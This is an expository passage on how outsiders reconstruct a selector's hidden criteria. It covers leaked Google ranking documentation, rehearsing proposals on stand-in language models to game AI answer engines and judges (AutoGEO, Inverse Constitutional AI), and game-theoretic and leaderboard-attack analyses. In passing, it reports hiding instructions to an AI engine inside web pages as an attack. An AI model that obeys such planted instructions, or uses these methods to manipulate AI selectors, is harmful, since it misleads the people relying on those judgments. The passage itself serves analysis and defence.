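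Google's official guidance may have made the mistake harder to correct. One trial exhibit defines a click signal by how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*, Google had denied for years that this mattered.

In May 2024, outsiders obtained a different kind of evidence, internal documentation for Google's search system. *Secrets from the Algorithm* (King, 2024) explains that Google had accidentally published it in a public code repository, where an automated service copied it. ProMarket reports that the documentation covered more than 14,000 attributes. Google confirmed that it was genuine but said that parts might be outdated or incomplete.

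Google's documentation names attributes but doesn't give their weights. ProMarket's comparison to a list of ingredients without the recipe therefore seems more accurate than Hobo's announcement that practitioners now had "the blueprints". A writer for Search Engine Land likewise thought that nobody outside Google knew how the ingredients fit together. Some attributes may have no weight at all, because Google might have recorded them for an experiment that ended years ago or for a purpose other than ranking. Similarly, a ministry's application form may ask how many people work at the transport office, although nobody considers the answer when judging the bus plan.

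Even a heavily weighted signal may not be worth improving. According to the exhibit that Search Engine Roundtable describes, Google's engineers craft signals by hand, often by putting data through an S-shaped function and choosing a threshold. Such a function is steep near the threshold and almost flat elsewhere, so a page far above or below the threshold would gain very little from improving that signal.

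A leaked list of attributes is still useful to someone who fits models to rankings, because it may include features the model left out. But by Zhu and colleagues' bound, fitting 14,000 weights instead of 17 would take roughly 800 times as many comparisons for the same error. Outsiders also can't measure many of the attributes. They may know that Google counts clicks, for example, but they can't see how many clicks a rival's page gets.

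### Rehearsing on a stand-in

Nobody outside Google can run Google's ranking system, but an AI selector may be much easier to imitate, because its builders will probably start from a language model that other people can also use. A proposer can then test proposals on a *stand-in*, which is the same model or a similar one.

The transport office could write fifty versions of its bus plan, have the stand-in judge them against each other, and submit only the winner, so the selector would see one ordinary proposal. The single-round schedule for locating the five weights needed 315 submissions, which is far too many for real bids, but a stand-in might judge them in an afternoon. Nobody else will have a record of these tests if the office runs a downloaded model on its own computers. If it uses a paid commercial model, the company may keep a log, but the ministry would not normally see it.

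*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows how far such rehearsal can go. It studies AI answer engines, which find relevant web pages and write an answer based on them. These engines are selectors too, since they base more of an answer on some competing pages than on others. Wu and colleagues built their own engines from small Gemini, GPT and Claude models and a fixed archive of web pages, as stand-ins for commercial services such as Google's AI Overviews.

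For each question, the engine received five pages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers measured a page's *visibility*, roughly its share of the answer, with earlier text counting more. They then took the two pages with the largest difference in visibility and asked a language model to explain why the engine had preferred one to the other. Their system, AutoGEO, condensed tens of thousands of these observations into a short list of written rules. For a Gemini engine answering research questions, the rules included stating the conclusion first, citing credible sources, covering every important part of the topic and acknowledging opposing views.

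In a test of the rules, a model rewrote one page to follow them, and the engine answered the question again. The page's average visibility rose from 20%, an equal share among five pages, to 44%. Earlier researchers had designed nine strategies by hand, and the best of these, making the text more fluent, raised visibility to 28%. With the rules, visibility rose from 19% to 35% on general questions and from 18% to 34% on shopping questions. Following the rules also worked better than hiding instructions to the engine in the page, an attack that reached 31%.

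Wu and colleagues call their method cooperative because the answers stayed about as good as before. This was broadly true of the Gemini engine, where several measures of quality improved slightly. With the Claude engine, however, one measure of how faithfully answers to research questions followed their sources fell from 97% to 85%, so some of the rewriting may have been closer to gaming than to improvement.

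The rules may also describe the engines less accurately than they seem to, because the researchers had asked the explaining model to consider factors such as completeness, relevance, structure and conciseness, and all of these appeared in its rules. The rules worked, so a proposer can use them anyway, but anyone who wants to know why an engine prefers certain pages should treat them with more caution.

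### How well the rules transfer

A proposer often won't know which model the selector uses, so it matters whether rules learned on one model work on another. Wu and colleagues labeled each rule with keywords and compared the models' keyword lists for research questions. Gemini and GPT shared 79% of the keywords that appeared on either of their lists, and Claude shared 84% with each of them. Rules from the Gemini engine also raised visibility on the other two engines, although each engine's own rules worked best.

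The overlap figures are probably too high, because Gemini models wrote the rules for all three engines and may have described different preferences in the same words. The improvement in visibility is better evidence that the engines' preferences are similar.

Changing the subject reduced the overlap far more than changing the model. With the same Gemini engine, the rules for research questions and general questions overlapped by 88%, but those for shopping questions overlapped with the other two lists by only 35% and 40%. The shopping rules included giving step-by-step instructions, technical specifications, and pros and cons. The transport office might therefore learn more from running real transport bids through another company's model than from running essays through the right one.

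Wu and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite pages according to the rules, rewarding it for following them, increasing the pages' visibility and preserving their meaning. Its rewrites raised visibility on research questions to 39%, at less than a hundredth of the cost of using a large model.

### Inferring written principles from choices

AutoGEO has to run the engine thousands of times, but *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) needs only a record of past judgments. It infers principles from those judgments, which reverses *Constitutional AI*, a way of training language models in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution.

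One method starts from pairs of texts and a record of which text in each pair a judge preferred. A language model reads each pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite text. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the method keeps a handful whose right predictions most outnumber their wrong ones. Finally, a model judges pairs by these principles, and the share of its judgments that match the originals measures how faithful the reconstruction is. Unlike a table of weights, this method works on proposals that have no numerical scores.

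In a first test, the researchers created 30 choices from three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Given the principles the method inferred, GPT-3.5 reproduced 87% of those choices on average.

A harder test took people's choices between AI answers and reversed them all, so that the answer most people liked less became the winner. Without any principles, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With principles inferred from 65 of them, it matched 66% of new ones, and using 324 choices gave a similar result, 61%. A run cost about $2.20. Someone who guessed that the choices had been reversed could have matched about 73% by reversing GPT-4o's own judgments.

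When the researchers left the choices as they were, the principles did not help GPT-4o, because its choices already matched most people's. This isn't surprising, since developers train such models on choices of this kind. An office that faces an AI selector with ordinary preferences may not need a reconstruction, since it can ask a similar model which plan is better. Written principles are more useful when the selector has unusual preferences.

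They can also expose preferences that no selector would put in writing. On 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, the principle of picking the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched the choice 57% of the time. On another dataset, picking the answer with a numbered list matched the choice in 73% of the cases where it applied, but it applied to only 12% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues warn that such figures don't show that anybody followed these principles. For example, people who seem to like long answers may like thorough ones instead.

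One model can use plain-language principles that another model inferred, but how well this works depends on the model reading them. Two Claude models could use a list that GPT-4o had inferred from the reversed choices, with some loss of accuracy. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with principles from GPT-4o, apparently because it could not follow instructions so contrary to its own preferences.

### When the selector has private instructions or data

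An AI selector's choices depend on the information it is given as well as the model it is built on. The ministry might supply details that a stand-in does not have, such as how much weight to give savings, which regions have priority, and what similar projects have cost in the past.

The reversed choices show the worst case for a stand-in. GPT-4o predicts what most people prefer well, but an office that rehearsed on it before facing a selector with the opposite preferences would have done worse than chance. A real ministry's instructions would probably adjust the model's preferences rather than reverse them. The stand-in would then be right about most plans but wrong about those that depend on the adjustment.

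Lacking the selector's private data causes a different problem. Bing and DuckDuckGo have expert engineers and can search much of the same web as Google, but the court found that they struggle with rare, local and very recent queries, partly because they receive too few of these queries to learn what users want. A stand-in without the ministry's data may similarly do poorly on unusual plans. The office could predict the decision on another bus merger fairly well, but its prediction for its first cable car proposal would be much less reliable.

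Picking the version that the stand-in model scores highest out of fifty makes such errors worse, because the top score is often too high. The office would be safer with a version that several different models score highly, since they are less likely to all make the same error.

The office can correct its stand-in more directly by asking it to judge past proposals and comparing its answers with the ministry's decisions. If the stand-in keeps favoring plans with deep emissions cuts that the ministry rejected, the office can tell it to give emissions less weight, then check whether it matches other past decisions better. Findeis and colleagues' method automates much of this work. This approach works only if there are enough published decisions and the ministry keeps the same model and instructions. Wu and colleagues expect website owners to monitor the engines continuously and update their rules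 as preferences change.

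## How long secrecy lasts over repeated rounds

Each decision the ministry publishes lets the office correct its stand-in a little further. The office needs a minimum number of decisions, whatever method it uses, because each one reveals a limited amount of information.

In the worked example, the office has to find the threshold and four of the weights. The fifth weight follows because the weights sum to 1. Suppose the office wants to place each of these five unknowns on one of 20 levels. If every combination is possible, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million. A yes-or-no decision can at best halve that number, which amounts to one *bit* of information. The base-2 logarithm of 3.2 million is about 21.6, so the office needs at least 22 decisions. If the selector instead picks one plan from a menu of ten, each choice can at best rule out nine tenths of the combinations, or about 3.3 bits, so the office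 needs at least seven choices.

One full ranking of ten plans is not enough to reconstruct the selector's criteria, even though its 3.6 million possible outcomes would be enough by the same count. The ranking is the same whatever the threshold, and most of those orders are impossible under any weights on five criteria.

A proposer can need far more questions than the minimum, as two extreme cases in a University of Washington lecture show. If the selector uses a pass mark, the proposer can find it among 1,000 possibilities in ten questions by repeatedly halving the range. But if the selector accepts exactly one plan out of 1,000, the proposer can only try them one by one, which may take 999 questions.

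Most records fall between these cases. A decision reveals a full bit of information only if the proposer thought both outcomes equally likely and the selector makes no mistakes.

| Type of decision | Bits per decision, at most | Decisions needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes equally likely | 1.00 | 22 |
| Both equally likely, but the selector errs at random one time in ten | 0.53 | about 41 |
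| Proposer is 90% sure of the outcome | 0.47 | about 46 |
| Proposer is 99% sure of the outcome | 0.08 | about 270 |

Each of the 30 probes in the line search halved an interval, so each gave a full bit of information. An office reading old decisions can't choose its probes this way. Most past plans were probably clear winners or clear losers, and some decisions repeat what others had already shown. An office that can submit its own plans should follow the rule in Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* and choose a plan that would be accepted under about half of the surviving weights.

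### Using a secret without revealing it

A selector might slow this learning by considering what each decision would reveal before making it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this kind of problem in the 1960s, in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). In their model, two players with directly opposed interests play the same game repeatedly. Chance picks one of several versions of the game at the start, with odds that both players know, but only one player learns which version it is. After each round, each player sees what the other did, but not necessarily the payoffs.

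*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008), a survey, gives a standard example with two versions, which can be pictured as an audit. Suppose the transport office exaggerates one of two figures in every bid, either savings or emissions cuts, and the ministry has time to check only one. The ministry secretly cares about only one of the figures, and the office thinks it is equally likely to be either. If the ministry catches an exaggeration in the figure it cares about, it gains 1 and the office loses 1. The two sides settle the penalties only at the end.

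| | Office exaggerates savings | Office exaggerates emissions cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministry checks savings** | 1 if it cares about savings, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| **Ministry checks emissions cuts** | 0 | 1 if it cares about emissions cuts, otherwise 0 |

If the ministry checks the figure it cares about, it gains 0.5 on average in the first round, because there is an even chance that the office exaggerated that figure. But the office then knows which figure the ministry cares about, so from the second round on it exaggerates the other one and the ministry gains nothing. The ministry's average gain per round falls to 0.25 over two rounds and 0.05 over ten.

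The ministry could instead ignore its own preference and toss a coin each time to decide which figure to check. Whichever figure the office exaggerates, there is a 1/2 chance that the ministry checks it and a 1/2 chance that the ministry cares about it. The ministry therefore averages 1/4 in every round, and the office learns nothing.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem implies that the ministry can't do better than 1/4 in the long run. Let p be the probability that the office assigns to the ministry caring about savings, and let u(p) be what the ministry can secure in one round if it ignores its secret. If it checks savings with probability x, it secures xp against an office that exaggerates savings, and (1 − x)(1 − p) against one that exaggerates emissions cuts. The best it can do is make the two equal, by setting x = 1 − p, which gives

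u(p) = p(1 − p)

The ministry could also let its checks depend partly on its secret. The office's estimate would then move from p to one of several new values that average to p, and the ministry would get the corresponding average of u. With two new values, that average lies on the straight line joining two points on the graph of u. By the theorem, the informed player's long-run value per round is cav u(p), the height at p of the lowest hump-shaped (concave) curve that never falls below u. The graph of p(1 − p) is already concave, so a line joining two of its points runs below the curve between them, and the ministry does best by revealing nothing.

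In other games, the best policy is to reveal all or part of the secret. Renault gives an example in which the informed player earns nothing in the long run by either using its secret fully or ignoring it, but earns 1 per round by revealing part of it. The player's first move shifts the other side's estimate from 50% to either 75% or 25%, and its later moves reveal nothing more.

The proof depends on a limit to how much the office's estimate can move. If the office reasons correctly, the expected value of its next estimate is its current one. For an estimate that starts at p, the squares of all later movements therefore add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, however many rounds there are. If the estimate starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.25, which movements of 5 percentage points per round would reach in 100 rounds. The ministry profits from its secret only when its actions depend on it, and those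 actions move the estimate. In the audit, the ministry's average payoff over T rounds can exceed 1/4 by at most 1/√T, which is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

### What carries over to a selector

A random audit still has some use, but a selector that accepts plans at random isn't applying its criteria, which are the reason it exists. Applying them will normally reveal some information about them in each round.

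The informed player can keep more of its advantage by revealing less about its actions. The theorem also covers games in which the players see only signals of each other's actions. In these games, the informed player can use its secret freely in any way that leaves the probabilities of those signals unchanged. For instance, a ministry could use its secret weights to choose which plans to reread, as long as outsiders don't learn which plans it reread and the rereading doesn't change the pattern of decisions.

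*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the single long-lived opponent with a series of opponents who each play once, like towns that each bid for a single project. The theorem still holds if these opponents see everything that happened before them. If they see it imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes do strictly better than against one long-lived opponent.

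The biggest difference is that a ministry and a transport office both want buses that people use. The ministry would often gain by telling the office what it is looking for, whereas in the audit anything the office learns hurts the ministry. For games in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed, Renault describes equilibria called *joint plans*. The informed player announces part of what it knows, both sides then follow an agreed pattern of actions, and each punishes the other for departing from it. The informed player must have no incentive to falsify the announcement. At least one such equilibrium always exists when both sides can see each other's actions.

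A ministry might therefore benefit from revealing that savings matter most if offices would respond by finding cheaper depots, and from keeping the weight on public support secret if they would respond with flattering surveys. The zero-sum theorem is a good guide only when offices would game a criterion rather than make real improvements.

### Why a false reputation wears out

A selector could mislead proposers about its criteria instead of hiding them. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a player can't keep up a false reputation forever if others observe its behavior imperfectly.

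One of their examples fits a ministry that would rather decide based on savings but wants offices to believe it decides based on equality. These are the ministry's payoffs in each round.

| | Offices invest in equality | Offices don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministry decides on equality** | 2 | 0 |
| **Ministry decides on savings** | 3 | 1 |

Choosing a plan by savings rather than equality always raises the ministry's payoff in the current round by 1. But the ministry also wants the offices to invest, which they do only if they think it is more likely than not to choose by equality. The offices see which plans win but not which criterion the ministry used, and plans that are good for equality win only somewhat more often when the ministry chooses by equality. The offices also think the ministry might be committed to always choosing by equality.

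When the offices are almost certain of this commitment, one surprising result hardly changes their minds, so the ministry can decide based on savings once with almost no damage to its reputation. The same is true in the next round and the one after. But the lapses add up, and eventually too few egalitarian plans win for the story to be believable. The offices could keep believing it in the long run only if they expected an uncommitted ministry to behave just like a committed one, and an uncommitted ministry would have no reason to do so. Cripps and colleagues show that in every equilibrium, if the commitment isn't real, the offices' belief in it shrinks to zero.

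The theorem has three main conditions:

- Every result must be possible whatever the ministry does, so that no single result proves anything.
- The frequencies of results must be enough to identify any fixed way of deciding, given sufficient time.
- The offices must have a single best response to the behavior that the ministry pretends to, and that behavior must not be in the ministry's own interest once they respond that way.

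A false reputation can last longer when everyone sees exactly what the ministry does. A single lapse would then expose the ministry, so fear of exposure can keep it deciding by equality forever. But such a ministry never applies its real criteria, so the deception gains it little beyond the offices' continued investment.

The theorem doesn't specify how many rounds the decline takes. Earlier work by Fudenberg and Levine, which Cripps and colleagues discuss, shows that a sufficiently patient player can expect an average payoff over the whole game, weighted toward early rounds, that is nearly as high as if the commitment were real. In the example, that is close to 2 per round. Even a temporary false reputation may therefore be well worth having.

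In the model, the offices learn that the ministry isn't committed to equality, and they already know what an uncommitted ministry wants. Real proposers would not know this, so they might detect a false claim about the criteria and still have to work out most of the weights.

### Offers, refusals and strategic rejection

So far, the office has treated a rejection as evidence that its plan did not meet the selector's criteria. But a selector may also reject a plan it would otherwise accept because it expects a better offer.

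In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) study a proposer who makes successive offers to a *vetoer*, whose preferences the proposer doesn't know. The policy is a single number. Each side has an ideal value and likes a policy less the further it is from that ideal. If the vetoer rejects an offer, the existing policy stays in force until the next offer. The game ends when the vetoer accepts. Both sides prefer to get gains sooner.

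Suppose the transport office wants to electrify its whole bus fleet, which is now all diesel. The ministry's secret ideal is either 40% or 75% electric, and it will accept any proposal at least as close to its ideal as the current 0%. A ministry with an ideal of 40% would therefore accept up to 80%, while one with an ideal of 75% would accept up to 100%. The office thinks there is a 70% chance that the ministry's ideal is 75%.

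If the office asks for 100% and drops to 80% after a refusal, the refusal doesn't reliably show that it is dealing with a 40% ministry. A patient 75% ministry can foresee the lower offer and much prefers it, so it has reason to reject 100%, even though 100% is better for it than keeping the diesel buses. This is called *strategic rejection*. Economists know the same problem from sellers who can't resist cutting their prices, which leads customers to wait. If offers only ever come down, a patient ministry of either kind ends up with about 80%.

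Ali and colleagues found that the proposer can often escape by starting low, a strategy they call *leapfrogging*. The office first offers slightly less than 50%. A 40% ministry accepts because it expects only unacceptable offers afterwards. A 75% ministry refuses because it likes 100% about as much as 50% and knows that 100% comes next. A refusal now reliably identifies a 75% ministry, and the office can insist on 100% because it no longer risks losing a 40% ministry.

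| What the office does | Average share of electric buses |
|---|---|
| Settles for 80% with either ministry | 80% |
| Offers just under 50%, then 100% | about 85% |
| Knows the ministry's ideal from the start | 94% |

If the office thought there was less than a 60% chance that it faced the 75% ministry, it would do better to settle for 80%. If it were almost certain it faced the 75% ministry, it would do nearly as well as an informed office, but its best sequence of offers would be more complicated.

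The paper's main theorem covers a vetoer whose ideal policy can lie anywhere in a range. When both sides are patient, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer does almost as well as it would if it could commit in advance to a sequence of offers, still without knowing the vetoer's ideal. The theorem assumes that the vetoer's loss grows with the square of the distance between the policy and the vetoer's ideal. It also assumes that the proposer's best one-shot arrangement would be to let the vetoer choose any policy between some minimum and the proposer's own ideal.

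The same game can also have an equilibrium that is much worse for the proposer. In it, the proposer starts with a high offer but concedes quickly, so the vetoer gets roughly its ideal outcome unless that ideal is extreme. Ali and colleagues suggest that norms determine which of the two equilibria occurs. The results also apply to a committee that decides by majority vote, as long as the proposer learns only whether each offer passed.

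*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) examines strategic rejection when a seller repeatedly offers a good to the same buyer and learns only whether she accepts the price. A seller who sets prices at random gets honest answers and soon has a good estimate of what the buyer would pay, but she answers honestly only because the seller isn't using her answers. If she cares about future rounds as much as the present one, no method lets the seller profit from what it has learned. In Aumann and Maschler's model, the informed player gives away information by using its secret. Here the seller is constrained too, because using what it learns gives the buyer a reason to lie.

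A selector can mislead the office with a single lie. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) points out that if a seller keeps halving the range of possible prices, a buyer who lies once can push later prices below half of what the good is worth to her. The line search has the same weakness. If the selector had falsely rejected the first test plan, which scored 7.80 on savings, the office would have searched only above that score and put the crossing at about 7.83 instead of 6.93. It would then have estimated the weight on savings at 0.20 instead of 0.30 and concluded that growth mattered most.

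When the selector lies, it loses a plan it would have liked to accept, and the benefit comes later. For the same reason, sellers in repeated auctions can learn from impatient buyers. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes methods that work by limiting how often a lie is worth telling. An official who expects to change jobs next year probably has little reason to turn down good plans for secrecy, but a permanent agency might.

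A selector could go further and behave consistently as if it had different criteria. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) considers a player who moves first and tries to learn the second player's preferences from its responses. The second player can always compute false preferences that, if it acts on them consistently, lead the first player to the outcome that is best for the second. The record of such a selector would contain no inconsistency to reveal the deception, but an office that reconstructed the false criteria would predict every decision correctly for as long as the selector kept acting on them.

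### When criteria stay secret

A selector's criteria can stay secret even after its last decision if there are few rounds. Five annual competitions with ten entrants each can produce only 100,000 different lists of winners. There are 3.2 million combinations of weights and threshold, so each list is consistent with at least 32 of them on average. A selector that will decide only once runs the least risk of exposure, and can use its secret as fully as the ministry did in the first audit.

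Secrecy also lasts longer when there are many criteria. With 50 criteria instead of five, the same calculation gives 216 bits, which would take at least 217 yes-or-no decisions to reveal. But if five of the 50 criteria carried most of the weight, a proposer who found those five could probably predict most decisions. Someone who only wants to know whether one particular plan will pass needs just one bit of information.

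Old decisions also lose their value if the selector's goals change. If the weights changed completely every five years, an office that saw one winner a year would see only five choices made under the same weights, fewer than the seven it needs. Cripps and colleagues likewise conclude that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player's type.

How long secrecy lasts depends heavily on whether proposers share what they know. Suppose ten offices each submit one plan a year, and the ministry tells each office only its own result. An office working alone learns at most one bit a year, so it needs at least 22 years to work out the criteria. If all ten pool their plans and results, or the ministry publishes every plan and decision, they learn up to ten bits a year, and the minimum falls to three years.

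## Ways to slow the reconstruction and what they cost

A ministry that wants to keep its criteria secret for longer can tell offices less about its decisions, leave part of each decision to chance, change the criteria, or try to catch offices that are testing it. Offices can respond to each measure, and each makes selection worse in some way.

### Giving less feedback

In the worked example, the office needs about 21.6 bits to determine the threshold and each weight to one of 20 levels. If the ministry reports a plan's total to two decimal places, each report gives up to 10 bits, so the office needs at least three reports. If the ministry rounds the total to a whole number, each report gives at most 3.5 bits and the office needs at least seven. If it reports only yes or no, each report gives at most one bit and the office needs at least 22.

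Rounded totals also have a weakness, because they let an office start a line search from any plan without first finding one close to the threshold. The reported number jumps at 5.5, 6.5 and so on, so every plan's total is within half a point of a jump.

Sending only the decision avoids this, but an office whose plan scored 5.95 then gets the same letter as one whose plan scored 2.00. The first office may abandon a plan that needed only a small repair, and the second may resubmit a hopeless one.

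Delaying results slows proposers who need each answer before they can choose the next probe. If the ministry held back each year's results for two more years, the six-round schedule for locating the weights would take 18 years instead of six. But offices could switch to the two-round schedule, which would take six years even with the delay and need 70 submissions instead of 30. The ministry can't hide the winners for long, because people will notice the new buses. Scores and reasons are easier to hold back, but an office would then enter the next two competitions without knowing what was wrong with its last plan.

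A cap on submissions limits each office but not a group of offices that share results. The cap also keeps the ministry from seeing an office's second idea, which may be better than its first.

### How contestants wear out a hidden test set

Machine learning contests provide measured evidence on limiting feedback. On sites such as Kaggle, contestants predict hidden answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Because they can submit repeatedly, the organizer uses a second set of hidden answers for the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often they can submit.

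*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at prediction. Suppose every hidden answer is yes or no. The contestant submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions against n hidden answers, the vote's accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n).

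*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulated the attack on 1,000 hidden answers. The leaderboard score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, although the same method would still score about 50% on new questions. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is much too fine to help. With 4,000 hidden answers, Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works for any rounding error up to about 1.6 percentage points.

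Publishing only ranks doesn't solve the problem either. Zheng's attacker opens two accounts and submits sets of guesses that differ in only one answer. The account that ranks higher has that answer right. By repeating this, the attacker can work out every hidden answer. Two cooperating transport offices could compare versions of a plan in the same way if the ministry published an exact ranking.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

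Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, publishes a new score only when a contestant has clearly improved. The organizer first chooses a margin η, then handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its score on the hidden answers.
2. If this beats the contestant's last published score by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the last published score again.

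The random guesses in the attack rarely beat the previous best by enough to trigger an update, so the attacker can't tell which ones to keep. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the required improvement, η, is 0.1, a contestant can see at most 11 updates, however many submissions they make.

With a suitable margin, the published score is very likely to differ from the true accuracy of the contestant's best submission by no more than a constant times

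(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 against 4,000 hidden answers raises this bound by only about 13%, while the error the attack can produce on an ordinary leaderboard grows about tenfold. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the worst-case error below the order of √(log(k) ÷ n). That limit is lower than their bound, so a better bound may be possible.

They reran the 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the Ladder would have done honest contestants little harm. But the contest was a weak test of the Ladder's protection, because the original leaderboard had shown little sign of overfitting. Zheng later found an attack that defeats the automatic version, but not the fixed-margin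 version.

The *reusable holdout* is a related method for checking many findings against the same hidden data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. When a researcher asks, for instance, how accurate a model is, the algorithm calculates the answer on both the public training data and the hidden data. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training answer, and the researcher learns only that the hidden data roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden answer with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

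The number of questions the method can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of large disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. A ministry could try something similar by publishing a rough scoring guide and correcting an office only when the guide is badly wrong about that office's plan.

Pooling accounts weakens the Ladder. Zheng shows that the error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts one person controls, so eight accounts double it. If every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each contestant, so that extra accounts don't help.

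### Why criteria are harder to protect than a test set

Everyone in these contests knows that the criterion is accuracy. The organizer hides only the answers, and can collect new ones when contestants have learned too much about the old ones. But a ministry that hides its weights can't replace them without choosing different plans.

The size of the secret matters even more. A set of 4,000 yes-or-no answers contains up to 4,000 bits. By Blum and Hardt's count, 1,000 submissions to the Ladder with a margin of 0.1 can reveal at most about 183 bits, so most of the answers stay hidden. But that limit is more than eight times the number of bits the office needs to reconstruct the ministry's criteria.

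The Ladder also can't hide the decisions. The office still sees whether each plan is funded, and the threshold doesn't change, so the office can continue a line search using only acceptances and rejections.

Decisions reveal less if acceptances are rare. Dwork and colleagues use this in another of their methods, which counts how many different records of answers are possible. If the ministry accepts at most five of 100 plans, there are about 79 million possible records, or 26 bits instead of the 100 bits possible without a limit. That is still enough in principle to reconstruct the criteria in the worked example. A ministry that rejected good plans to keep its acceptance rate low would also give up a lot for secrecy.

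### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Suppose the ministry accepts a plan with total s with probability

P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × (s − 6)))

where a larger b means more consistent decisions. This is the logit model again, but here the ministry is inconsistent on purpose. Say the office wants to know whether one of its plans scores 5.90 or 6.10, and thinks both equally likely.

| b | Chance of accepting 5.90 | Chance of accepting 6.10 | Bits per decision | Decisions needed to be 95% sure | Chance of rejecting a plan scoring 7.00 |
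|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 0.16 | 11 | Less than 0.01% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 0.028 | about 67 | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 0.007 | about 270 | 12% |

Random choice can slow the office considerably. When b is low, halving it means the office needs about four times as many decisions to reach the same confidence. But the randomness averages out, and the office doesn't have to submit the same plan 270 times, because it can fit a logit model to combine the evidence from different plans.

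When b is 2, the ministry rejects one in eight plans that score 7.00, such as the safe-cycling scheme, and accepts about 4% of plans that score 4.45, such as the lopsided one. The quantilizer also gives up some quality by choosing at random, but its randomness is meant to avoid disasters, not to hide its criteria.

Random decisions also reward offices for resubmitting rejected plans. If the ministry makes a fresh draw each time, a plan that scores 5.90 has an 83% chance of getting through within three attempts. The ministry could use the same draw for identical plans, but an office might then get a new draw by changing a trivial detail.

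The ministry could instead add noise only to the scores it publishes, without making its decisions worse. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a rejected plan with a true total of 5.80 would receive a published score above the threshold about one time in three, and its proposer would reasonably want an explanation. The decisions would also still reveal as much about the ministry's criteria as before.

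### Randomness with published criteria

Random choice can discourage gaming even when proposers know the rule. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which half of the applicants are qualified. Posing as qualified lowers an unqualified applicant's payoff by 0.5, and acceptance raises it by 1. If the selector accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified applicants will pose as qualified, and only half of the selector's decisions will be right, the same as if it accepted everyone or no one.

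Suppose the selector instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't. Faking now raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5, which equals the cost of faking. Applicants in the model fake only if the gain exceeds the cost, so nobody does. The selector is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% overall. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best randomized rule is always at least as accurate as the best deterministic one, and sometimes more accurate.

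The improvement depends on how much gaming costs. Braverman and Garg measure a rule by its accuracy minus what qualified applicants spend on changing their features. They show that, under some conditions on the costs, there is always a best rule in which the chance of acceptance rises slowly enough that nobody gains by changing their features. Suppose faking one point on a plan's total costs a fifth of what acceptance is worth. Such a rule could raise the chance of acceptance by at most 20 percentage points for each point on the total, for example from 0% at 3.5 to 100% at 8.5. The safe-cycling scheme would then have a 70% chance, and the lopsided plan 19%. If faking cost even less, selection would be close to a lottery.

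Randomizing also requires applicants to trust that the selector will keep doing it. Once nobody is faking, the selector can see who is qualified, so it would do better to drop the randomness and reject everyone else. Applicants who expect this will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomized rule that beats the best deterministic one gives the selector this incentive to abandon it. A ministry would therefore have to commit to the random rule, perhaps by holding the draw in public. Braverman and Garg also note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes.

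They suggest making the information noisy instead. If unqualified applicants look qualified half the time by chance, a selector that accepts everyone who looks qualified is again right 75% of the time, and it can't remove the noise afterwards. A ministry might do this by agreeing to see only a rough estimate of each plan's savings.

Noise can also make selection fairer. In one of Braverman and Garg's models, two groups are equally qualified, but one can game the selection rule more easily. The most accurate single rule makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whether gaming is easier or harder for that group. With enough noise, nobody in either group has a reason to game, and the rule is equally accurate for both. In some cases, overall accuracy also rises.

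### Criteria that really change

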